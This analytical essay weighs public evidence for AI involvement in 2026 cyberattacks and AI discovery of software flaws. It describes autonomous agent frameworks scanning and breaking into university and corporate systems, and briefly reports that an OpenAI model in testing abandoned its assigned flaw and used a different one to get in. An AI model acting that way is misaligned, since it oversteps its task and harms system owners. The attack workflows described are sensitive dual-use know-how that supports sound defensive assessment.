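In May 2026 Google announced that, for the first time, it had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the exploit, a Python script that bypasses two-factor authentication (a second login step after the password) in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. Prominent criminal groups had planned to use the script against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before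 it began. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with the exploit's use.

Google had no record of anyone prompting a model, so it inferred AI's role from the exploit code, which contained many tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The score is the strongest sign. Security professionals rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a standard scale called CVSS, normally after someone has reported them, and nobody had reported this one. A criminal could have worked out a score privately but would gain nothing by writing it into an attack script. A language model trained on thousands of published exploits might well add one by imitating them.

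The code's style, including its comments and invented score, is good evidence that AI wrote it but no evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person who found the flaw and asked a chatbot to write the script would have got the same result. To illustrate with made-up numbers how much the evidence for the two claims can differ, suppose that code in this style is 30 times as probable if AI rather than a person wrote it, and that a flaw of this type is three times as probable if AI rather than a person found it.

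| Explanation | Before examining the code | After considering its style | After also considering the type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the flaw and wrote the code | 10% | 19% | 42% |
| A person found the flaw and AI wrote the code | 40% | 77% | 56% |
| Nobody used AI | 50% | 3% | 2% |

The code's style raises the probability that AI wrote it from 50% to 97%, but leaves the odds between the first two explanations at 1 to 4. Only the type of flaw changes those odds, and the factor of three may be too high. The flaw was a logic error, a fixed exception that a developer had written into the rules for the second login step. Google argues that language models are good at spotting such contradictions and that conventional scanning tools, which look for crashes and mishandled input, are not. But the rival explanation is that a person found the flaw by reading the code, and people find logic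 errors too. If they find them as readily as models do, the factor is 1 and the probability that AI found the flaw stays at 19%.

Google said it had high confidence that the criminals had used a model "to support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. The evidence it cites is the structure and content of the exploits, which is much better evidence that a model helped weaponize the flaw than that it helped discover it, though Google may have other evidence that it did not publish. "Support" could also mean as little as asking a model to explain a piece of code. SiliconANGLE called the case the first confirmed one of its kind, which is a stronger claim than Google's "we believe".

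The exploit is also limited evidence of dangerous AI capability. It works only for someone who already has a valid username and password, so the criminals would have had to steal those first. Google does not think they used its Gemini model and does not name another, so no company can use the finding to judge whether its own model has reached a capability threshold.

Inferences from code style will probably become less reliable. Attackers can delete comments, and as more programmers of every kind use AI, its traces in code will reveal less about whether the attacker needed it. AI-written exploits may also fail. After the makers of PHP, a widely used web programming language, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), and defenders had to check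 each one.

Some malicious code contains much better evidence of AI use because it calls a model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a program that spies on Android phones, contains a fixed prompt and the name of a Gemini model. It sends the model a description of the screen and uses the reply to decide where to tap or swipe. Investigators can therefore confirm that AI is involved and identify the model without guessing from the code's formatting. The task requires only modest ability, though, since the model just has to navigate a phone's menus.

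### Traces on victims' machines and decoys

Code alone rarely shows how an attack unfolded. A victim's logs do, but a command looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. Investigators learn more when the attacker runs the AI on the compromised systems. In the second quarter of 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated an intruder who had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to attack others. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the intruder planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords and access keys in under six hours, using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. Agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and switched network addresses without manual help. The intruder obtained thousands of third parties' credentials.

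The investigators could describe the instructions in such detail presumably because the intruder had assembled the system on the victim's infrastructure. The case is limited as evidence of what the agents could do, because the intruder had already broken in before they started, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) mentions preconfigured playbooks that drove the scanning and harvesting. The agents were therefore carrying out a prepared method quickly and at scale, and did not have to find a way into a difficult target. Google wrote in its 8 September report on the case that it had not yet seen attackers deploy fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

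In other cases, the attacker supplies part of the evidence. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack on a company's network that used more than 50 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. Unit 42 thought the same work would have taken human red teams about two weeks. During negotiations, the attacker told the team that it had used frontier models and agent frameworks built for attacks. Extortionists benefit from seeming formidable, so this claim is weak evidence by itself. The speed and breadth of the intrusion are consistent with the claim, but a larger group of people with good scripts might leave similar traces.

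Decoy servers can capture some information about attacks that victims' logs can't provide. ARTEX is an open-source framework that uses agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's worldwide network of decoy servers received requests from ARTEX agents that included operating memory from real campaigns, according to CJ Moses, an Amazon security chief. An agent's memory can show what it was working on and what it had already tried, but investigators see only the part that the agent happened to send.

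Frameworks of this kind also leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports Google's view that attackers are currently giving up stealth for speed. Investigators can therefore often identify the framework even when they can't tell which model it used.

### The exploit_agent server

Attackers' own machines hold the best records, but an open server may not contain a log of what the agents did. On 16 November 2026 Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its analysts had found a multi-agent system called exploit_agent on an open staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen files. The operator had connected the system to several models, both frontier and locally run.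 According to Help Net Security, exploit_agent compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it.

The makers have already fixed these flaws, so they are not zero-days, but many users will not yet have installed the fixes. Such flaws are also easier to find than zero-days. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that attackers can concentrate on a few sources, such as code versions, release notes and published research, while a search for zero-days requires broader analysis. The find is therefore evidence that AI can shorten the time between a fix and an attack, but it would be weak evidence that AI has reached a threshold for finding unknown flaws.

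The same server held data stolen from victims and signs that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator could have stolen the data without help from a model, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for planting webshells (small programs that give an intruder lasting control of a website). NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google did not establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent had led to the theft, or say how many organisations the operator had attacked. A comment in the configuration file labelled the AI model keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests a trial.

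In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google senior analyst Kelli Vanderlee called the case the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate everything from finding a flaw to using it to gain unauthorised access to organisations. The published evidence supports the claim that someone built such a system and aimed it at real websites, but leaves open whether it ever got into one. For example, Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* reports that the material on the server includes an analysis of access controls in the WordPress plugin Spectra, which proves that the system examined that code but not that it found a flaw there. The Italian outlet also warns against treating the Russian comments in the configuration file as reliable proof of where the operator came from.

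### A session in which the agent failed

Unit 42 obtained a much fuller record from a Chinese-speaking attacker because the attacker's agent exposed it. The attacker ran Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and sent the agent commands through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder. This exposed the whole workspace to the internet, including keys, target lists, exploit scripts and session logs.

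Unit 42 found no operator input after the initial task in one session, on 7 May 2026. The agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and located 84 installations. The exploit failed because it depended on settings that the vulnerable target did not use. The agent then gave up on Langflow, surveyed ten product families and chose n8n, a program for automating office workflows, partly because its public exploit was popular with other programmers. A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 25,209 copies of n8n in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed about 40 and found three with a vulnerable version. The n8n exploit needed an upload form that worked without a login, and the agent found none on those three or on more than 50 others. The recovered log ends there and shows no successful break-ins.

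The same attacker had more success working manually, using conventional scanners and scripts to take data from three organisations through a flaw in a Citrix networking product and to run commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming notebook. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and autonomous work. The agent's results are hard to compare directly with the human's because the two used different exploits on different products. AI may also have helped with the manual work. The attacker had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where exploits were being developed, but had limited the storage of its responses, so Unit 42 could not verify whether Codex did any of the work.

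OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and that it had already disabled an account it believed belonged to this campaign. The server did not contain this information, and neither OpenAI nor Unit 42 could have described the campaign as fully on its own.

Unit 42 concludes that autonomous attack cycles are "operationally viable" and that this one failed by a narrow margin, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. The log partly supports the first point, because the agent chose its targets, recognised that it was stuck and changed its plan, all apparently without help. The second point is much weaker, because nearly every failed attack would have worked on a target that met the exploit's requirements. Unit 42 also writes that the system did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, but an ordinary script can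 check a program's version at 40 addresses just as fast. The change of plan is better evidence of ability, although the new plan also failed.

### The Cairn attack on East Asian universities

In September 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team found a server that its operator had left open without a password. The server was running Cairn, another open-source framework for penetration testing with agents, and held the operator's prompts, the project settings and the agents' output. The team used these to reconstruct about 48 hours of attacks on universities in East Asia outside mainland China. The attacks, which included both long failures and a striking success, began on 8 September, the same day that Google published its statement about not having seen fully autonomous pipelines.

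Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* reports that the operator at first did little beyond giving the agents a list of network addresses and the goal "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on the target). The agents chose every step towards that goal.

At one university, the attackers spent about 16 hours on a Redis database server that accepted connections without a password. They tried several known ways of using that access to take control of the machine, then attacked another service running on it. When these attempts failed, they used a flaw in a neighbouring program to map the internal network, then tried passwords on other services, but none worked. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* gives the total as 148 actions.

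The agents' next long, failed attack targeted a computing server at a different university, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). The agents collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. They spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on several login systems, but none worked.

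The agents finally got in through MONAI Label, an open-source program that researchers use to annotate medical images with AI assistance. They worked out how to communicate with the program, tested its upload function, and found that a manipulated filename let them write files anywhere on the server. They wrote such a file about 11 minutes after they started mapping the program's interface. In a later session, they used the same flaw to plant code that gave them root access, the highest level of control. The headline in IBTimes UK wrongly implies that the 11 minutes included taking over the server.

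The operator then stepped in for one session, giving the agents a connection into a second university's network and telling them to attack other machines there. That network ran the same vulnerable software, and Amazon's analysts believe the attacker had used the new flaw to break in and set up the connection.

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because its team found no fix, advisory, bug report or earlier mention in vulnerability databases. It has only moderate confidence that the operator has links to China. That judgement rests on the language of the prompts, the time zone in the scripts and China's plausible strategic interest in the universities, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*. An error in this attribution would not affect the evidence about the agents.

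This is far better evidence of AI discovery than Google's case from May. The logs connect the agents' tests of the upload function to the working exploit, so nobody has to infer who found the flaw from the style of a script. Outsiders can also check the flaw, because MONAI Label's developers published an advisory on 18 November and a corrected version four days later. They rated the flaw critical. By contrast, Anthropic did not name the product in which the exploit foundry described in its 2026 report had found flaws.

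The agents found a path traversal flaw, which is an old and familiar type. The software was a specialised research tool that had probably received less scrutiny than a commercial product. After the attack, the developers advised users to keep the program off untrusted networks, switch on authentication and run it without high privileges, so the university may well have skipped some of these precautions. The case shows that agents could find and use an unknown flaw in a poorly defended target without being told where to look, but it doesn't show that they could do so in a well-defended company.

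The successful search took 11 minutes, less than 1% of the more than 22 hours spent on that search and the two long failures combined. The 148 actions against the Redis server averaged one every six and a half minutes, a pace a person could match, although Mynavi News describes them as sequences of operations and each may have contained many commands. The persistence is more impressive than the speed, since few people would keep working on an unpromising server for 16 hours.

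The rule of three also does not apply to these numbers. The 30,000 failed logins do not show that the agents' chance of breaking in was below one in 10,000, because they were all variations on one approach to a single university's systems and all depended on whether any of the guessed passwords was in use. For estimating how often agents break into servers, they count as one failed attempt, and the 148 actions count as another. Calculating the true success rate would require the number of addresses on the operator's list and the outcome at each.

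### How often Cairn attacks succeed

In October, the security firm NorForge found more than 20 open Cairn control panels and traced them to three groups of criminals seeking money, Help Net Security reports. The largest group, which was Chinese-speaking, had run more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against targets in the United States, Japan and Australia. About one task in ten succeeded, and the successful tasks took just under 23 hours on average.

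A 10% success rate can be enough for a criminal who doesn't mind who the victim is. If tasks succeed independently, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n, which passes 90% at 22 tasks. Agents can work on these in parallel, so this need not take much longer than one task. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry has a much harder problem, because repeated attempts on the same network are not independent and may all fail for the same reason. The same success rate can therefore mean a serious danger from one kind of attacker and a minor one from another. The danger also depends on the goals the operators had set, which might have ranged from reading a file to taking over a network.

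Palo Alto Networks reported a higher success rate. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) attributes a series of Cairn attacks to a group it suspects of having links to China. The group ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. It gained access to or took data from ten of them, according to Jones's *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (2026). It obtained dozens of valid credentials, created administrator accounts inside a working system and exposed more than a million personal records at one organisation. UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found zero-day flaw in 11 minutes* adds that the agents altered a document used for voting on an industry standard.

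Ten out of 19 is about 53%, five times NorForge's figure, but the comparison is weak evidence about which agents were better. Palo Alto Networks counted organisations while NorForge counted tasks, and an attacker may run several tasks against one organisation. The targets also differed, and the definitions of success may have too. The attackers got in mostly through weak passwords, ways around login checks and old, published flaws. Although these organisations were sensitive, the campaign is evidence about automating familiar methods against unpatched or badly configured systems.

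Such weaknesses had already allowed widespread damage without a capable agent. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes an unsophisticated Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in early 2026. Amazon saw no use of software flaws in those devices, only exposed management ports and weak passwords with no second login step. Amazon credits AI with letting an unskilled person work at that scale. This claim of uplift is plausible, but the case offers no comparison with ordinary tools.

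Amazon was the fourth firm to document Cairn in real attacks, after NorForge, Palo Alto Networks and Gambit Security. Gambit used the attacker's staging server to reconstruct a campaign against online shops. The attacker combined Cairn with two other harnesses, compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 records of unexpired payment cards. These figures measure the harm but not the agents' reliability, because there is no count of the shops they failed to enter.

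The four firms studied different operations and, as far as their accounts show, different victims, so their findings are largely independent. But at least three of them relied on machines that attackers had failed to secure, which makes careless attackers easier to study than careful ones. This hardly weakens the claim that agents in a free harness can break into poorly defended systems with little human direction, because a careless attacker's break-in still shows that it is possible, but it matters a great deal for any estimate of how common such attacks are.

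The four cases are less helpful to a company deciding whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Help Net Security named the harness used in the university attacks but not the model. In the Palo Alto Networks case, the attackers used open-source models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which users can run on their own machines without any provider's safeguards. A break-in with one of these models is direct evidence only about that model in that harness. A company whose model clearly outperforms both at hacking could still infer that its own model, in the same harness and with its safeguards off, could probably do at least as much. The company can test this by running its model in Cairn against copies of the systems that the weaker models broke into, which is far easier than ruling the ability out.

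## Previously unknown software flaws found by AI

The agents that broke in through MONAI Label found one previously unknown flaw during an attack. Companies that use AI to look for software flaws so that developers can fix them have found thousands, and have published far more about their methods.

Finding a new flaw is strong evidence of ability partly because the model can't have recalled it, whereas recall can help on tests that use published flaws. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in which an OpenAI model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to get in.

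The other reason is that a computer can often check the result. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A model can supply an input that triggers the suspected error, and a standard tool will detect the error if it is real. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

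Neither safeguard covers everything. A model may recognise a new flaw because it resembles a published one in similar software, although human researchers work that way too. Someone may already have reported the flaw without the searchers knowing. Logic errors, like the one in Google's May case, cause no crash, so a person has to decide whether the program is misbehaving.

These discoveries are also only partly field evidence. The software is real and nobody planted the flaws, but the searcher is usually a well-funded defender that has the source code and can run the program thousands of times on its own machines without resistance. Attackers can search open-source software in the same way, so these conditions matter much less for judging whether AI can find a flaw than whether it can exploit one. An exploit must work on someone else's computer, which may have unfamiliar settings and be monitored.

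Reports of AI discoveries often run three abilities together:

| Ability | What the model has to do | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Notice an error somewhere in a large body of code | Trigger the error, or ask the software's maintainers |
| Judging | Decide whether the error endangers security, and how badly | Compare the model's rating with those of experts |
| Exploiting | Turn the flaw into a working attack | Run the attack on a test machine with its normal defences on |

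### Early discoveries

Google's Naptime project, whose harness had greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's hacking test, grew into an agent called Big Sleep. In late 2024, Big Sleep found a memory error in a development version of SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before the official release. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

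The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, ended in August 2025. In the final, the teams' automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws (77%) that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These are better evidence that the systems can discover unknown flaws, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others the systems missed. The results that follow lack a detection rate for the same reason.

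*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how a single researcher, Heelan, used OpenAI's o3 model to find a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that shares files over a network. A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Heelan considered the flaw a good test because the model had to work out how the program could get into an unusual state and then see that a later step relied on data that no longer existed. By early 2026, Anthropic had counted more than 500 previously unknown flaws that Claude had found in well-tested open-source software.

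### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described a month of using Claude Mythos Preview to search real software for flaws. The model had scored at or near the maximum on most of Anthropic's hacking tests, and the company had decided not to release it to the public.

The researchers used a simple setup. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container without internet access and started Claude Code with a prompt that amounted to asking for a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it either reported a flaw, with steps to reproduce it, or concluded that there was none.

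The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The researchers then gave each copy of the model a different file to focus on, starting with the highest-rated, so that many copies wouldn't find the same flaw. Another copy reviewed each report to confirm that the flaw was real and important, and human contractors checked the most serious findings before Anthropic told the maintainers. For almost all the flaws, nobody intervened between the first prompt and the model's report.

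Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can acknowledge separate stretches of it so that the sender repeats only the missing parts. OpenBSD checked where an acknowledged stretch ended but not where it began. The missing check was harmless by itself, but Mythos Preview discovered that combining it with a second mistake and the way computer arithmetic wraps around at very large numbers could make two contradictory conditions appear true at once. An outsider could use this to crash OpenBSD computers remotely, but not to take control of them.

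Finding this flaw is good evidence that AI can reason about code, because each part of the flaw looked harmless or impossible until someone combined them. The flaw's age is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nobody had reported it in 27 years, but that doesn't show how many skilled people had looked at those lines.

### The cost of a search and the cost of a lucky run

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. The whole search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only with hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

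The same search produced several dozen other findings. Assuming a total of 40, the average cost was at most $500 per finding. A defender who wants to fix everything can use that average, but an attacker who needs one flaw this serious should count the full $20,000.

The $20,000 estimate for the cost of finding another such flaw is uncertain because it rests on one success. If the runs had been identical and independent, one success in 1,000 would be consistent with a true success rate between about 0.0025% and 0.56% (95% confidence interval). At $20 a run, the expected cost of another success would be between roughly $3,600 and $790,000.

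But the runs were not identical, because they concentrated on different files. Mythos Preview might find the flaw every time it examined the right file, or only once in a hundred tries. In the first case, nearly all the money went to searching the wrong files. Anthropic has not published the number of runs on the right file, so outsiders can't tell which is true. The figures also cover only the cost of running the model, and apparently not the staff who built the harness or the contractors who checked the model's reports.

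A search of FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, found several flaws, including one that had been there for 16 years. The search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. A criminal group could afford that, even if the true cost were several times higher.

### How well the model judges a flaw

Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%. These percentages measure agreement on severity, not how many flaws the model missed or could exploit.

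Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public dashboard of flaws found by its models. By 2 November 2026, the comparison covered 1,868 reports, and exact agreement was almost unchanged at 88%. The dashboard also breaks down the ratings by level, unlike the April figure.

| Claude's rating | Reports | Reviewers gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
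| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

Raters who assigned levels at random in these proportions would agree 46% of the time, so the model's ratings are clearly better than chance. But they are least reliable at the top level, where mistakes matter most. Reviewers lowered 132 of its 302 critical ratings, 22 of them to medium or low. In April, Carlini and colleagues estimated that if the early agreement held, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical flaws waiting for review. At the later rate, reviewers would agree with about 560 of every thousand critical ratings. The later sample includes findings from other Claude models, so Mythos Preview alone may do better or worse.

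The dashboard also shows that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates proposed by Anthropic's models and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the remainder, because Anthropic sends the most serious candidates for review first. The confirmed count also includes flaws that someone had already reported, which are therefore not zero-days, and flaws that the maintainers will probably never fix because outsiders can't normally reach the affected code.

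Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, more than 3,000 of them without an independent check, and maintainers had fixed 629. Anthropic considers fixes the more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers have no stake in Anthropic's reputation and fixing a flaw takes work, so 629 is a sound minimum for the number of real flaws found, and the true number is almost certainly much higher.

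### Where exploitation failed

Mythos Preview was far less consistent at exploiting flaws than at finding them. It found many errors in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Linux's several layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to produce a working exploit. The researchers thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard for anyone to exploit.

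The model did better when it started with an ordinary user's access to a Linux machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to gain full control. Its best remote result was on FreeBSD, another operating system. Working for several hours without human help, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of certain file servers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the usual defences did not apply to that part of FreeBSD. The contrast with Linux suggests that, in April, well-defended systems could still block the model's remote attacks even when it had found a way to cause an error.

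For flaws that were already public, the researchers came closer to reporting how many attempts succeeded and failed. They gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded, so the results establish only that it could exploit more than 20% of the full list. Recall may have helped, because the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases involving known flaws.

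Another comparison tested the models on Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, misreports this as 181 usable attacks from flaws that Mythos itself had found. The number is a count of successful attempts, and the target was a test program without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws, but weak evidence about attacks on people who use Firefox.

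Anthropic also reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find the most dangerous kinds of flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. This shows that a user may not need to understand the attack, but Anthropic does not say how many engineers tried or how often they failed.

### Checking secret claims with hashes

When Anthropic published its April account, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, and describing the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic therefore published hashes of 15 documents. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. With the hash function Anthropic used, nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash or to construct two different documents with the same hash. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can compute its hash and check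 whether it matches the one published in April.

A match between the released document and the hash proves that Anthropic had that exact document when it published the hash. Before the release, the hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty. Even a matching document does not show that the model worked alone, but it lets outsiders test the flaw and rules out that Anthropic wrote the claim later to fit someone else's discovery.

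Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer. For any flaw reported by 7 April, that period had ended by 20 August. A July copy of the account still listed all 15 documents only as hashes. By November the dashboard gave details of nearly 100 flaws with CVE numbers, some of which fit what Anthropic had described in April. One of them is in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in a language designed to prevent memory errors, and lets a customer's system write outside its permitted memory on the host. Firecracker is very probably the unnamed monitor in the April account, but only the original document can confirm this, because the dashboard uses a longer type of hash that can't be compared directly with the April hashes.

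The dashboard extends the scheme to 7,349 findings. If Anthropic withdraws one, its hash stays on the list with a note, so the company can't quietly drop a wrong claim. The listed dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the hashes. To prove when a claim existed, an outsider needs a dated copy of the page. The list also covers only about a fifth of the candidates, so it is not a full record of attempts.

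### One flaw in curl

The results were much less impressive for curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes that he accepted Anthropic's offer of access, waited for weeks and eventually received a report that someone else had produced with Mythos. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The curl team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not present as security flaws, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

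One in five is far below the 94.2% that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed. If each finding independently had a 94.2% chance of being valid, the probability of at most one valid finding in five would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the two figures must measure different things. Anthropic's reviewers accept some flaws that maintainers would dismiss, and they may have accepted the three that the curl team rejected. The type of flaw also matters. The curl report contained no memory errors, so no automatic check could weed out mistakes before people saw them.

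Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing and saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, flaws than earlier tools. But other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so, as he points out, the easy flaws were gone. The report also came from an initial scan, in which copies of the model read the files and the main session checked their findings against the source code, whereas Anthropic's OpenBSD search used a thousand runs and tested its guesses by running the software. The curl result is therefore a fair measure of what one more scan adds to a heavily checked program, but a poor measure of the most the model can do.

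The scan probably missed many flaws. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported at the end of June that the security company AISLE had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. Some of the 18 may have been known before the scan or entered the code after it, but this is unlikely to be true of all of them.

Stenberg writes that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws, much better than traditional tools, and that anyone with some time and curiosity can now find such flaws. In one respect, this is a stronger claim about danger than Anthropic's, because it applies to models that everyone can use.

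### Recognising a flaw in selected code

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort) describes how AISLE tested a similar claim by giving the code that contained Anthropic's showcase flaws to eight small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to detect. One model identified the whole chain of errors, another identified part of it, and a third classified the code as robust.

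This task was much easier than Anthropic's. The models received the one function that mattered, so they skipped most of the search that cost Anthropic up to $20,000. For FreeBSD, the prompt also identified which value came from outside. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection, and Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show that small models could find and exploit such flaws by themselves.

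After a reader's challenge, Fort later ran six models three times each on both the flawed and the fixed versions of the FreeBSD function. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the fixed version in 12. A warning was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present, which makes it very weak evidence of a flaw. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed, a model that flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the others would produce 6,670 warnings, of which ten would be correct. Real programs would probably produce fewer false alarms, since most code looks less suspicious than a newly repaired function, but checking the warnings would still be most of the work.

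One small model raised no false alarms on the fixed version, but it was run only three times, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 63%.

Fort replies that a good harness can do this checking. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits from the view that the harness matters more than the model, just as Anthropic benefits from the opposite view. AISLE's results support its view better than the tests do. Since mid-2025 the company has found more than 180 flaws with CVE numbers in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. It used models from several companies, including Anthropic, and got its best results with models from other companies. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a follow-up in which the company searched for new flaws only after checking that its scanner detected known ones and did not flag repaired code.

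This evidence makes it very likely that finding zero-days did not require Mythos Preview, though exploiting them may have. The models Fort tested discussed sensibly how someone might attack FreeBSD, but none came up with the method Mythos Preview used to get around the main practical obstacle. AISLE did not test whether the models' alternatives would work.

### GPT-6 Cyber and Firefox

Firefox is the best place to see whether newer models find flaws that older ones missed, because researchers have searched it with several strong models in turn. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos Preview then found 271. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, to find 81 more that Mozilla rated as high severity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6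 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026).

Mozilla decided how serious the flaws were and has released fixes for many of them, which makes this stronger evidence than a company's rating of its own findings. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead stressed that several generations of frontier models had already helped to harden the browser. The 81 flaws are therefore evidence that GPT-6 Cyber can find flaws that earlier searches missed, but a longer search, a better harness or code added since then might partly explain the extra flaws. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to test an older model on the same version of Firefox with the same budget.

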